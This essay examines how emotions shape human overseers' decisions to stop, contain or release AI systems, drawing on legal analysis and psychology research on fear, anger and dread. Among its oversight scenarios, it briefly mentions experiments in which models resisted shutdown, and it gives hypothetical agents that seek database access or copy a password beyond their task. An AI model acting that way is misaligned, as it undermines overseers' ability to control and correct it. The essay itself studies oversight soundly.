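# How emotion affects human decisions to shut down, contain or release AI systems

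## The decision to stop, contain or release an AI system

Human oversight of an AI system means that people watch what the system does and step in when it seems likely to cause harm. An overseer is a person with the authority to stop the system, cut it off from the outside world, or release it or its outputs. An overseer may have weeks to decide and colleagues to consult, or only a few minutes and an incomplete log file. Either way, the decision depends on a judgement about risk, and psychologists have found over several decades that fear, anger, stress and the prospect of regret can change such judgements. Most of their experiments used gambles, questionnaires or other laboratory tasks, and few involved AI, so applying the results to overseers takes some care.

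### Shutdown, containment and release

Shutdown stops a system from running. Containment cuts the system off from networks, tools or users without deleting it. Release lets the system or its outputs reach users or the wider world.

In practice, no single switch stops, contains or releases an AI system, least of all an AI agent, which is a model that can act directly through tools such as code, browsers and payment accounts. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Perez (2026) identifies at least six places where someone can halt a running agent: the model, the interfaces to its tools, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the processors underneath, and the electricity supply. Different firms usually control them. If the model's provider stops it from producing new output, instructions already issued may still be carried out. If the deployer (the organisation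 using the system) blocks one tool, the agent's program may use another route. Halting the agent at any of the six places does not recall an email already sent or reverse a payment already made.

A shutdown is only partly reversible. A developer that keeps the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can start it again. But cutting the power may corrupt the logs needed to work out what went wrong, and the people and services that depended on the system will have gone without it while it was off.

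Containment appeals largely because it is easier to undo. In August 2026, OpenAI contained its unreleased model Astra by moving it into isolated test environments. Milder interventions are also possible. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) distinguishes an emergency stop, which ends a process, from an interruption, after which the system resumes its work. Herrmann's example is a driver who pauses an automatic parking manoeuvre until a group of small children has passed. An overseer who can pause a system faces an easier decision than one who can only shut it down.

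Of the three decisions, release varies the most in how easily it can be reversed. A company can withdraw a model that it serves from its own computers, but it cannot recall copies of weights it has published. Even after a withdrawal, users keep what they obtained while they had access. Perez describes a recent case in which Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, with filters that sent requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Three days later the US Commerce Department, citing a demonstrated way around the safeguards, ordered the company to bar all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and from Mythos 5, a version with fewer restrictions. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Access returned in stages, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July, after Anthropic had trained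 a new filter that blocked the bypass.

The people who make these decisions range from a technician to officials in a government department. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides human oversight into layers. In the real-time layer, someone watches the system as it works and can halt it or override a single output, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-written report before it reaches the patient's file. In the systemic layer, developers review results over days or weeks and retrain or redesign the system. In the compliance layer, officers enforce laws and contracts. Momentary emotions can affect decisions most in the real-time layer, where the decision can't wait for them to fade. Decisions made far above the operator's level can also come fast, as the Fable order did. Perez cites an Axios report that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply with it.

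Whether stopping an AI system is drastic or cautious depends on what the system does. In a chemical plant, the running process can keep heat and pressure in check, so an abrupt halt can cause the explosion or toxic release that the operators feared. An AI system that allocates electricity or triages patients may be more like that plant than like a chatbot. California's S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. But if a model could help someone attack such infrastructure, releasing it is the step that cannot be reversed. In the Fable case, the two sides disagreed about which step was extreme. The government treated continued access as the danger. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any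 harm.

Caution can favor either stopping an AI system or leaving it running, which matters for the study of emotion. A frightened overseer may fear what the system will do, or what will happen to a hospital that relies on it if they shut it down.

### The decision threshold

Let p be the probability that an AI system will do serious harm if it keeps running, and H the loss from that harm. Let S be the loss from stopping a system that would have done no harm. Assume for now that stopping the system prevents the harm completely.

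Letting the system run has an expected cost of pH. Stopping it wastes S in the cases where no harm was coming, and those have probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of stopping is (1 − p)S. Stopping is cheaper when

pH > (1 − p)S.

Collecting the terms in p gives p(S + H) > S, and therefore

p > S / (S + H).

The right-hand side is the decision threshold, the probability of harm above which stopping has the lower expected loss. It depends only on the ratio of H to S. If the harm would be 49 times as bad as a needless stop (S = 1, H = 49), the threshold is 1/50, or 2%.

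| Probability of harm (p) | Expected cost of running (pH) | Expected cost of stopping ((1 − p)S) | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.49 | 0.99 | Let it run |
| 2% | 0.98 | 0.98 | No difference |
| 3% | 1.47 | 0.97 | Stop |

By shifting an overseer's estimate of p, emotion can change the decision only when that estimate starts near the threshold. An overseer who puts p at 1% lets the system run, but stops it if fear raises the estimate to 3%. If fear tripled an estimate of 0.1%, the overseer would still let the system run, and an overseer who started at 10% would have stopped it anyway.

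For very bad harms, even a low probability can justify intervening, so the decision can depend on whether the risk is 1% or 3%. Overseers seldom have the records they would need to tell the difference. Perez notes, for example, that experiments in which models resisted shutdown show that such behaviour is possible, but not how often it occurs in the real world.

The threshold can vary widely with S and H. If the system runs a city's water supply and an unnecessary stop would be as bad as the harm, S equals H and the threshold is 50%. If containment would prevent the same harm as a shutdown but do only a fifth as much damage, S falls to 0.2 and the threshold for containing is about 0.4%. An overseer who estimates a 1% chance of harm should then contain the system, even though a full shutdown would not be justified. The same reasoning applies to release, with withholding the system in place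 of stopping it, but H has to include the harm from anything that can't be recalled after release.

The weakest part of the formula is its assumption that stopping the system prevents all the harm. If stopping prevents only a fraction q of the harm, because some of the damage is already done or the agent is still running elsewhere, the threshold becomes S / (S + qH). When q is one half, the threshold rises from 2% to nearly 4%, and the frightened overseer at 3% would do better to let the system run or look for a more effective way to stop it.

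The decision can be wrong in two ways. A needless stop halts a system that would have done no harm, and a missed stop lets a system keep running that then does harm. Perez illustrates both errors with a simple stop mechanism, the red button beside an escalator. In February 2026 a man fell at the foot of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his clothing caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and a few briefly tried to pull him free, but nobody pressed the marked button until a transit employee did. He died ten days later. Washington's transit authority had once worried about needless stops, and kept its buttons inconspicuous because it feared that pranksters would press them and throw riders off their feet.

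It is hard to say how often people fail to stop an AI system when they should, or stop one needlessly. Perez had two language models from different laboratories code some 1,400 reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms from AI. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents that remained after screening, nobody stopped the system. This figure doesn't measure how often people hesitated, because where a stop had been possible in principle, people usually lacked the legal authority or the technical means to carry it out. Many of these cases therefore involved no decision for an emotion to influence. Because the database collects harms, it includes missed stops but mostly omits needless ones.

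Organisations can judge overseers in the same lopsided way. Gaube and colleagues define the effectiveness of oversight as a reduction in the likelihood and severity of harm from the system. By that standard alone, someone who switched everything off would get the highest rating. But they also describe a more demanding kind of oversight, the most demanding in their account, in which people intervene on faulty outputs and leave sound ones alone, and so also reduce the risks of human intervention.

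### Where emotion enters

*Emotion and Decision Making* (Lerner, Li and colleagues, 2014), a review of 35 years of research, defines an emotion as a coordinated reaction to an event that matters for survival. The reaction includes changes in thought and in the body, a subjective feeling, and a tendency to act, for example to approach or withdraw. The review describes a mood as more diffuse and needing no particular trigger.

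The most important distinction for overseers is between integral and incidental emotions. An integral emotion arises from the decision itself, such as fear of what a system may do if it keeps running. An incidental emotion has an unrelated cause but carries over into the decision. An overseer who quarrelled with a colleague before the shift may still be angry when the alarm goes off, and may blame the system's developers more readily for it. Lerner and colleagues report that people usually do not notice this carry-over.

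Emotions also differ in how people read the situation, which psychologists call an appraisal. An appraisal includes how uncertain events seem, who or what controls them, and who is responsible. Fear and anger are both unpleasant, but fear comes with a sense that events are uncertain and beyond one's control, and anger with a sense that somebody is to blame. Lerner and colleagues argue that the appraisal outlasts the event that caused it and affects later judgements, so we learn little from knowing that an overseer feels bad unless we also know which emotion they feel.

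Their review ends with a general model of how emotion affects a choice. Expected emotions are people's predictions of how they would feel about an outcome, which they use to value it. Current emotions, felt at the moment of choice, change how people weigh the probabilities and outcomes, how carefully they think, and what they are trying to achieve. The model assumes a single choice between fixed options with no chance to look for more information. An overseer usually can look for more, and can often contain the system while looking, so the formula for the threshold also needs to include how emotion affects the decision to look for more information.

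Emotion may change the estimate of p itself, as with the overseer whose estimate rose from 1% to 3%. It may also change how much the estimate matters to the decision. A person who can think only of the catastrophe may respond to a 0.1% chance much as they would to a 3% chance, in which case the threshold no longer affects what they decide.

An anxious overseer might stop the system at the first alert, or might keep asking for more logs while it runs. Either could be right, depending on what further evidence could show and how quickly harm could occur.

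Overseers decide based on how large S and H feel to them, which may differ from their true values. An overseer who dreads being blamed for a false alarm may act as though S were 5 instead of 1. That raises the threshold from 2% to about 9%, so a system with a 3% chance of doing harm keeps running. If the harm feels three times as large as it is, the threshold drops to about 0.7%, and the overseer stops a system with a 1% chance of doing harm. In both cases, the overseer's estimate of p may be sound.

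Finally, a person can judge that stopping is right and still not do it. The formula compares the losses from two options but does not cover whether the person then acts. Perhaps some of the people on the station staircase saw that the man was in danger. The video does not show what they felt, and the case does not prove that emotion had an effect, but it does show that recognising a hazard and stopping it are separate steps.

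An emotional decision can still be justified if the emotion follows the evidence about p, H and S. Suppose the overseer becomes afraid after reading a log entry in which the agent copies a password it had no reason to touch. The probability of harm really has gone up, and raising the estimate from 1% to 3% may be the right response. If the fear came instead from a film the night before, the same estimate and decision would not be justified. A calm overseer who read the log and kept the estimate at 1% would be making a mistake.

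Some research suggests that people make worse decisions when such feelings are absent. Lerner and colleagues describe patients with injuries to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a part of the brain that helps to combine emotion with thought. In experiments, these patients kept choosing a riskier financial option over a safer one, even to the point of bankruptcy, although they understood that it was the worse choice. Measurements of their skin's electrical response suggested that they lacked the bodily warning that other players got. Gambling experiments on people with brain injuries differ greatly from decisions about AI systems, so the finding supports only the modest claim that fear can provide useful information. Even fear that arises from the decision itself can mislead. The same review gives the example of a traveller who is afraid of flying and drives instead, at a greater risk of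 death over the same distance.

### What the law requires, and what it leaves to the overseer

Rules that set out in advance who stops a system, and on what evidence, could limit the influence of emotion. The best-known legal provision on the subject is Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which covers high-risk systems, including AI used in employment, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. It requires providers to build these systems so that the people overseeing them can intervene or interrupt them "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings the system to a halt in a safe state. It does not specify who should stop a system or what evidence would justify doing so.

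This duty does not yet apply. It was due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it. According to the National Law Review, the amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026. The Act's revised *Article 113* sets a start date of 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of how they are used. For high-risk AI embedded in products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, the federation of Europe's leasing industry.

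Even once it applies, Perez argues, the provision will guarantee a stop button but leave open who may order its use, on what evidence, and with what consequences if the stop turns out to be late or wrongful. It doesn't define a safe state or give any public authority the power to press the button. Article 26(5) separately requires the deployer to suspend its use of a high-risk system when it has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used according to the instructions. But the provider writes those instructions, and the deployer has to decide whether there is enough reason to suspend use, often without being able to inspect the model. The Act also doesn't settle who may put a halted system back into service, or on what evidence. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments and found a binding stop requirement of any kind in seven.

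The law requires somebody to make stopping possible, but it does not set the formula's threshold or the standard of evidence for p. Gaube and colleagues identify a similar gap from a human-factors perspective. By their definition, overseers intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or legal provisions call for it, but the open questions they list include who is qualified to oversee and under what conditions oversight can work at all. They also warn against making a person responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so. Someone in that position would have good reason to be afraid but could do little about the danger.

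Older industries have been more specific about who can order a shutdown. After a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery, California required refineries to authorize every employee to recommend a shutdown on safety grounds, and to authorize the qualified operator in charge of the unit to order one. The rule doesn't remove the operator's fear of being wrong, but everyone on the site knows whose decision it is.

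## Fear, anger and the judgement of risk

Psychologists long assumed that all unpleasant emotions, including fear and anger, affect judgements of risk in the same way. In 1983 Johnson and Tversky used newspaper stories to put people in a good or bad mood, then asked them how many people die each year of heart attacks and other causes. Those in a bad mood gave higher numbers. On that evidence, angry and frightened overseers should both overestimate the danger from an AI system.

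In 2000 the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner proposed that anger, unlike fear, makes risks look smaller. Their main paper on the subject had almost 5,000 citations by March 2022. Larger studies have since weakened several of its claims, including the widely accepted one that fear makes people choose the safer option.

### The appraisal-tendency framework

Lerner and Keltner (2000), in *Beyond valence*, called their theory the appraisal-tendency framework because it begins with how a person appraises an event. Earlier research had found that appraisals differ along six dimensions: how certain the event seems, how pleasant it is, how much attention it draws, how much effort it will take, whether people or circumstances control it, and who is responsible. Fear goes with low certainty and low control, while anger goes with high certainty, high control and blame.

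An emotion directs a person's attention, memory and judgement towards the event that caused it, which helps them deal with that event. The appraisal behind the emotion also carries over to later, unrelated situations. Lerner and Keltner call this an appraisal tendency.

People judge a hazard as more dangerous when it seems poorly understood and when nobody seems able to control it. Fear and anger differ on both points, so a frightened person should see more risk in a new situation, and an angry person less.

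Suppose an overseer skids on an icy road while driving to work, and an hour later an AI agent stops answering routine queries. According to the framework, if the overseer is still frightened, the silence will seem unexplained and hard to control. If the overseer is instead angry because another driver forced the car off the road, the same silence will seem more like somebody's configuration mistake, which the overseer could fix. The evidence about the agent is the same in both cases, but the angry overseer would estimate a lower probability of harm.

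Lerner and Keltner expected the carry-over to end when the original problem has been solved, even if the feeling persists, or when people start paying attention to how they are reaching their judgement. Making people accountable for their judgement can encourage this attention.

The theory covers both passing emotions and temperament, so the studies that followed come in two kinds. Some measure how prone people are to fear or anger. Others induce the emotion with a film, a memory or a writing task and compare the results with another group's. Only the second kind can show that the emotion caused the difference, but temperament also matters when choosing people to oversee AI systems.

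### The original studies

Lerner and Keltner first tested the theory on 97 undergraduates at the University of California. The students answered questionnaires about how easily they felt fear, for instance of snakes or enclosed places, and how easily they felt anger, with items such as "Other drivers on the road infuriate me". They then estimated the number of annual deaths in the United States from each of twelve causes, including brain cancer, strokes and floods. For reference, the researchers told them that car accidents kill 50,000 people a year.

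The more fearful students gave higher estimates, and the angrier ones gave lower estimates. The analysis separated the two tendencies statistically because students prone to one emotion were often prone to the other. Both results only just reached the usual standard of statistical significance. A questionnaire about temperament also could not show what caused the estimates. Fearful people may have given higher estimates because they had lived through more danger, although Lerner and Keltner noted that, if anything, angry people lead riskier lives.

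*Fear, anger, and risk* (2001) reported four studies. In the first, 75 students chose between two programmes to fight a disease outbreak, one with a certain result and one that was a gamble. Fearful students tended to prefer the certain result, while angry students were more willing to gamble. In the second, 601 students compared their own chances of various events, such as having a heart attack or marrying someone wealthy, with those of their peers. Fearful students were pessimistic, but angry students were optimistic and resembled happy students more than fearful ones.

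The third study, with 118 participants, found a much larger gap between angry and fearful people when an event's certainty and controllability were open to interpretation. The framework predicts this, since an appraisal tendency can only fill in what the situation leaves open. It also suggests that an overseer would be more susceptible when a log is ambiguous than when it clearly shows an attack or clearly shows nothing. In the fourth study, participants made to feel angry were again more optimistic than those made to feel afraid, and their sense of control statistically accounted for the difference.

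Some of the statistical evidence in Lerner and Keltner's 2001 paper was weak. The first and third studies included p-values of 0.055 and 0.08, above the conventional limit of 0.05, which they justified by using a more lenient one-tailed test. In the third study they also sorted people into fearful, angry and happy groups, which discards information about everyone in between.

### Later evidence on fear

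*The influence of fear on risk taking* (Wake, Wormwood and Satpute, 2020) is the largest synthesis of the research on fear. This meta-analysis combines 136 effects from 68 samples, with 9,544 participants in total, and covers both risky choices and estimates of risk. The average correlation between fear and caution was 0.22, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If you picked a frightened and a calm participant at random, the frightened one would be the more cautious about 62 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance. In experiments that induced fear, the average correlation was 0.15, which lowers the figure to about 58 in 100.

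Individual effects varied widely around these averages, from −0.52, where fear went with much more risk-taking, to 0.84, where it went with much less. The average was higher among people with clinical anxiety (0.33) and in tasks with real rewards (0.30), but results varied widely within those groups too. Wake and colleagues found no significant relationship between how much a study frightened people and the size of its effect, so we can't assume that a terrified overseer will be much more cautious than a slightly worried one.

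This evidence is thin on the choices AI overseers usually face, which are between losses. Laboratory gambles mostly offer gains, such as a sure $10 against a 50% chance of $20. The average correlation was 0.23 for gains and −0.05 for losses, but only five effects involved losses, and the difference was not statistically significant. *Relief from incidental fear evokes exuberant risk taking* cites an earlier experiment with the opposite pattern, in which the threat of an electric shock made people avoid gambles that included losses, but not gambles with only gains.

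That paper's own experiment found no clear drop in risk-taking while participants were afraid of a shock, but their risk-taking rose once the threat had passed. If overseers react the same way, the main concern may be the hour after a false alarm, when a relieved overseer considers the next release request.

Temperament predicts risky choices poorly. Hurd, Price and De Jesus (2024), in *Trait Anxiety and Domain-Specific Risk Taking*, combined 40 correlations from 10 samples and found an average of −0.04, close to zero, between anxiety and self-reported risk-taking. *Fear From Afar, Not So Risky After All* found that the relationship could reverse, depending on how far people mentally stepped back from a situation. When the researchers induced fear and anger, neither risk preferences nor risk estimates differed between the emotions.

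*Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments* (Lu, Efendić and Feldman, 2025) is the closest retest of the 2001 paper. It was a registered report, meaning that reviewers approved the plan before data collection. It combined the first three of Lerner and Keltner's studies into one survey of 780 Americans, with an average age of 43. Fearful people again gave more pessimistic estimates of their own future, but fear had no detectable relationship with their choices in the disease problem (correlation −0.03).

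The disease problem may have stopped working as a test. The survey took place in 2022, after two years of a real pandemic, and Lu and colleagues also did not find the usual effect of describing the outcomes as lives saved or lives lost. Chambers (2024) recommended the finished report under the title *Mixed evidence for the Appraisal-Tendency Framework*.

### Later evidence on anger, and the largest experiment

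The results for anger in the same survey were more complicated. Angrier people were somewhat more willing to gamble, as the framework predicts, although the correlation was only 0.10. They were also more optimistic about good events, such as professional recognition. But they were more pessimistic about bad events, such as car accidents and cancer, as were more fearful people. The finding on bad events matters most here because an overseer is usually estimating the chance of something bad. It contradicts the idea that an anger-prone overseer will underestimate the danger.

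Even the overall link between anger and optimism appeared only after Lu and colleagues adjusted for fear and happiness. Before that adjustment, angrier people in the survey were slightly less optimistic than others (a correlation of −0.15). Anger and fear tend to occur in the same people, so an organisation that picked an irritable overseer would probably get an anxious one as well.

Two meta-analyses of experiments with induced emotion reached conflicting conclusions about whether fear or anger affects risk-taking. *The influence of incidental emotions on decision-making under risk and uncertainty* (2022), by Bartholomeyczik, Gusenbauer and Treffers, covered 28 experiments. It found that anger increased people's preference for risky options but found no evidence that fear had an effect. *Emotions and financial risk-taking in the lab* (2023) pooled 114 effects from 26 articles and found a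 small effect of fear and, on average, none of anger. The second analysis considered only financial risks, which may explain part of the disagreement. The results may also differ because the underlying experiments are small and noisy, which makes the findings depend on which ones an analyst includes.

Ferrer, Maclay and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Effects of Anger on Risk-Taking*, reported that anger's effect on risk-taking differs between males and females. An average across both could therefore depend on the proportion of each in the samples.

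*Incidental emotions and financial risk-taking* (2026) reports a later, much larger experiment that found no significant effect of either emotion on risk-taking. The researchers recruited about 7,000 people online, nearly three-quarters as many as in Wake's 68 samples combined. Participants watched film clips meant to evoke calm, happiness, fear and anxiety, sadness, or a mixture of sadness, anger and disgust, then made risky choices for real money. The researchers had published their analysis plan in advance, and a separate group's ratings confirmed that the clips strongly evoked the intended feelings. No group took significantly more or less risk than the control group, which saw no clips.

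I would give this experiment more weight than either of the two meta-analyses of induced emotion, because it was large and the researchers fixed their analysis before seeing the results. But the clips did not isolate anger from sadness and disgust, and the fear they induced was of something in a film. Viewers had no reason to think the film was relevant to the money.

### Fear and anger about the decision itself

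Overseers are often afraid of the system they are judging, or angry with the people who built it. Experiments that use film clips to induce emotion may reveal little about those feelings. In *Preliminary evidence for differential effects of integral and incidental emotions*, Ferrer and Ellis (2021) tested whether researchers can treat emotions about the thing being judged (integral) and emotions from an unrelated source (incidental) as interchangeable. They pooled eight experiments with 5,336 participants. They kept the emotion the same and varied the questions that followed, so that some participants judged the threat that had frightened or angered them and others judged a different one.

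Anger about something else lowered people's estimates of risk, as Lerner and Keltner would expect, but anger about the threat itself raised them. Even when emotions about the threat and emotions about something else changed estimates in the same direction, those about the threat had a larger effect.

For an overseer, this reverses the usual prediction about anger. Someone who is furious about a parking fine may underestimate the danger from an AI system, but someone who is furious because the developer hid a security flaw in that system may overestimate it. Ferrer and Ellis call their evidence preliminary, and most research on integral emotion concerns health and other personal risks, so this is not a settled result about AI. It does show why an overseer's fear of the system can have an effect even when an experiment with unrelated film clips finds none.

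Measured worry seems to be similarly specific. In *What's the Risk?*, people who worried a lot gave higher estimates than people who worried little for their chance of meeting everyday triggers for fear, but not for their chance of meeting a spider or a snake. So an overseer who worries about AI may overestimate the risk from an AI agent without overestimating the risk of, say, a power failure.

People who fear a real danger can still pay attention to the odds. In *The impact of pandemic-related worry on cognitive functioning and risk-taking*, da Silva Castanheira, Sharp and Otto (2021) tested 1,517 people in the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic. The more worried participants processed information more slowly and had more trouble keeping their current goal in mind. Yet in a gambling task, their choices followed the stated probabilities more closely.

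The evidence for the four claims people usually draw from the 2001 paper therefore differs depending on whether researchers measured the emotion or induced it.

| Claim | Measured emotion | Induced emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Fear raises estimates of harm | Supported by Lu and colleagues | Some support, probably stronger when the fear concerns the same danger |
| Fear makes people choose the safer option | Weak or absent outside clinical groups | Small at most, and absent in the largest experiment |
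| Anger lowers estimates of harm | Contradicted for bad events by Lu and colleagues | True of unrelated anger in Ferrer and Ellis, reversed when the anger concerned the same danger |
| Anger makes people choose the riskier option | Supported, but the effect is very small | Disputed, and no effect from clips that mixed anger with sadness and disgust |

### Blame, punishment and support for tougher measures

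Anger also affects whom people blame, how carefully they think and how they want to respond. *Portrait of The Angry Decision Maker* (Lerner and Tiedens, 2006) reviews this research. In one set of experiments, sad people tended to blame an ambiguous event on circumstances, while angry people blamed it on somebody. In another, people who were angry for unrelated reasons trusted their co-workers less.

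In a 1998 experiment, Lerner, Goldberg and Tetlock made some participants angry and then asked them to judge fictional negligence cases unrelated to the cause of their anger. The angry participants blamed the defendants more and chose harsher punishments than participants in a neutral state did. They also used fewer of the facts that would have helped them tell the cases apart.

In a second study by the same three researchers, published in 1999, participants became angry after learning about a crime. They judged later, unrelated cases more harshly if the criminal had gone free on a technicality, but not if the court had punished him, even though the crime had made them just as angry. This fits the idea that anger stops carrying over once somebody has dealt with the original problem. An overseer whose complaint about a developer has gone unanswered for months may judge that developer's next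 incident more harshly than one who received an apology and a fix.

Several other experiments in the review suggest that anger makes people think less carefully. Angry participants relied more on stereotypes than sad ones did. Compared with worried participants, they paid less attention to the quality of an argument and more to superficial cues. Less careful thinking does not by itself favour stopping a system or letting it run. An angry overseer might act on the first line of a log without reading the rest, shutting the system down if that line is alarming or leaving it running if it is reassuring.

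The research on anger and optimism applies less well to oversight than it might seem. Lerner and Tiedens point out that angry people are optimistic about their own prospects. They do not expect the world in general to go well. In one experiment, they thought it more likely than sad people did that a used-car dealer would knowingly sell someone a bad car. An overseer usually has to judge the danger to patients, customers or strangers, and confidence about one's own prospects may not lower that estimate. The first study from 2000 is an exception, because the students in it estimated deaths across the whole country.

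Self-confidence could still matter if an angry overseer leaves a misbehaving system running because they are sure they can step in later. This prediction follows from the framework's claim about control, but these experiments did not test it.

The best evidence from a real emergency comes from the weeks after 11 September 2001. For *Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism* (2003), Lerner and three colleagues studied a nationally representative sample of 973 Americans aged 13 to 88. They measured fear and anger soon after the attacks. About two months after the attacks, they asked some participants to write about what made them most angry and others to write about what made them afraid.

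Fear led people to estimate the risks as higher and plan more precautions, and anger did the opposite. This held for emotions people already felt and for those the writing task induced, and it extended to everyday risks such as catching the flu. Men were less pessimistic than women, and differences in emotion accounted for 60 to 80% of that gap.

Anger and fear also had different effects on people's policy views. According to ScienceNOW (2003), the news service of the journal *Science*, angry people thought further attacks less likely than frightened people did, yet supported tougher policies. This suggests that people did not back tough measures only because they expected more attacks. In another experiment, described in the review by Lerner and Tiedens, participants who thought of their own group as strong wanted to take action against a rival group when they were angry with it, but fear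 of the rival group did not produce this wish.

This result is hard to reconcile with Ferrer and Ellis. The participants were angry about the attacks and were judging the risk of further attacks, so their anger should have raised their estimates. One possible explanation is that the study compared anger with fear. Lerner and Tiedens describe the induced anger as producing optimism relative to induced fear, but both emotions could have raised estimates above those of a calm person, with fear raising them more. Several of the early findings on anger have this weakness, because they show that angry people differ from frightened ones but not that anger lowers perceived risk.

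The policy results suggest that an angry official may demand a drastic step, such as forcing a company to withdraw its AI model, without believing that the danger is especially high. The official may want to punish the company or reassert control. Their support for a shutdown could therefore rise while their estimate of p stays the same or even falls. But the results come from citizens answering a survey about terrorism, who, unlike an official, had no authority to act and no responsibility for the consequences.

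### Which option counts as safe

In most gambling experiments, the safe option is obvious. A sure $10 is safer than a coin toss for $20, so if fear makes people avoid risk, frightened people should take the $10 more often. An overseer deciding whether to shut down an AI system has to judge which option is safer, so fear would make a shutdown more likely only if the overseer sees shutting down as the safer option.

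Wake and colleagues define a risky choice as one whose outcomes vary more. They point out that in medicine, risk means the chance of loss or damage. The two definitions often agree, but an option that is certain to cause moderate harm has no risk under the first and a great deal under the second.

An overseer at a software company might notice that an AI agent rewriting code on test servers, with no customers connected, has requested access to the live customer database, which it does not need for the task. If the overseer stops the agent, the engineers lose an afternoon's work and restart it the next morning. If it keeps running, probably nothing will happen, but it might expose the records of thousands of people. Stopping is plainly safe and brings a small, nearly certain loss, so letting the agent run is the gamble. Fear should therefore favour stopping, whether it raises the overseer's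 estimate of harm or makes the gamble less attractive.

The laboratory results give a rough idea of how much fear might affect an overseer's decision to stop an agent. If half of all calm overseers would stop it, an effect of the size Wake and colleagues found for induced fear would raise the share among frightened overseers to about 62%. If the evidence were weaker and only 5% of calm overseers would stop it, fear would raise the share to about 9%. These estimates assume that fear has the same effect on decisions about AI systems as on gambles, which nobody has shown. The true effect could be zero, as in the 2026 experiment, or larger, because this overseer is afraid of the agent itself.

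The effect of anger is harder to predict, even in this simple case. If the overseer is angry with the engineer who gave the agent too many permissions, they may stop the agent at once, partly to make a point. Or they may decide that the engineer's mistake explains everything and that the agent is harmless.

Suppose an AI system controls the infusion pumps that deliver drugs to twenty patients on an intensive care ward. At 3 a.m. the overseer sees that it has changed two doses for no recorded reason. The changes are small and may be correct. If the overseer switched the system off, the few nurses on duty would have to set all the pumps by hand, and some patients would probably get a dose late.

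Suppose an overseer estimates a 2% chance of serious injury if an AI system keeps running and a 3% chance if they switch it off, and the injuries would be equally bad. Leaving it on is the better choice. Lerner and Keltner's original theory is that fear makes new situations look riskier in general. If fear doubles both estimates, to 4% and 6%, the overseer is more worried but makes the same decision.

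The decision changes only if fear affects one estimate more than the other. An overseer who keeps picturing the system giving a fatal overdose might raise the estimated risk of leaving it on to 4%, keep the estimated risk of switching it off at 3%, and so switch it off. Another, who once saw a ward struggle through a power cut, might picture the pumps standing idle, raise the estimated risk of switching the system off to 6%, and be even more determined to leave it on. Both are frightened and avoiding what they see as the risk. Such uneven changes are plausible, given the finding that worriers overestimate mainly the events they worry about.

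We could predict little about what the ward's overseer will do from how afraid they are, unless we also knew what they are afraid of. That may depend on their training and recent experience. An overseer who has rehearsed the switch to manual control with the night staff has a better estimate of its risk and less reason to fear it.

Fear may also change what an overseer is trying to achieve, without changing either estimate. *All Negative Moods are Not equal* argues that anxiety and sadness shift people's motives in different ways. An anxious overseer on the ward might mainly want the uncertainty to end. Switching the system off would end the uncertainty about what it will do next, but the overseer would then not know whether the nurses can keep up. Phoning a doctor to check the two doses might resolve more uncertainty than switching the system off or leaving it on. A third option, such as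 locking each pump at the last dose a doctor approved, would limit what the system can do while patients continue to be treated. This could appeal both to overseers who fear what the system will do and to those who fear leaving patients untreated.

The danger an overseer wants to avoid may also come from other people. Wake and colleagues describe an experiment by Kugler, Connolly and Ordóñez in which participants could guarantee themselves a sum of money only by refusing to cooperate with a partner, which might sour relations. It is one of the few studies in which fear was associated with more financial risk-taking. Perhaps the frightened participants saw upsetting their partner as the greater danger. For some overseers, stopping a colleague's project the night before its launch would carry a similar risk, even if little else would be lost by stopping the system.

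When people decide whether to release an AI system, holding it back often looks like the sure option because the developer can still release it later, but this depends on who is judging. If a model is good at finding security flaws, an official who fears that criminals will use it to attack hospitals will want to hold it back. A hospital's head of security may fear that criminals already have a similar tool, and will want the model released so that the hospital can find its own security flaws before criminals do.

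## Dread and insensitivity to probability

An overseer can be terrified of an AI system without overestimating the chance that it will do harm. The overseer might sincerely put that chance at one in a thousand, yet still feel unable to leave the system running because the possible outcome is so awful. Dread is fear of an outcome that seems catastrophic and beyond one's control. Three theories from the early 2000s describe how dread could affect this decision, and they differ on what happens to the overseer's estimate.

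### Three theories of dread

The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues found that people's sense of how risky a technology is depends partly on how much dread it evokes, and not only on how likely and how severe the harm would be. They later proposed the affect heuristic, in which people use a general good or bad feeling about a thing to judge both its risks and its benefits. People tend to see riskier activities as less beneficial, even though risky activities tend to have large benefits, because people wouldn't otherwise put up with them.

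An experiment from 2000 found that telling people a technology was riskier made them think it less beneficial, and telling them it was more beneficial made them think it safer. Efendic (2021), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the experiment in two larger studies and again found a strong negative relationship between perceived risk and perceived benefit, across three technologies. The result fits the affect heuristic but does not prove that feelings are responsible, because people might reason that a well-made product is likely to be both safe and useful.

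An overseer's bad feeling about a system could therefore change two terms of the threshold formula. Suppose the threshold is 2% and dislike of the system raises the overseer's estimate of the probability of harm from 1% to 1.5%, which is still too low to justify stopping it. But dislike also makes the system seem less useful. If that reduces the apparent loss from a needless stop by 40%, the threshold falls to about 1.2%, below the overseer's estimate, and the overseer stops the system.

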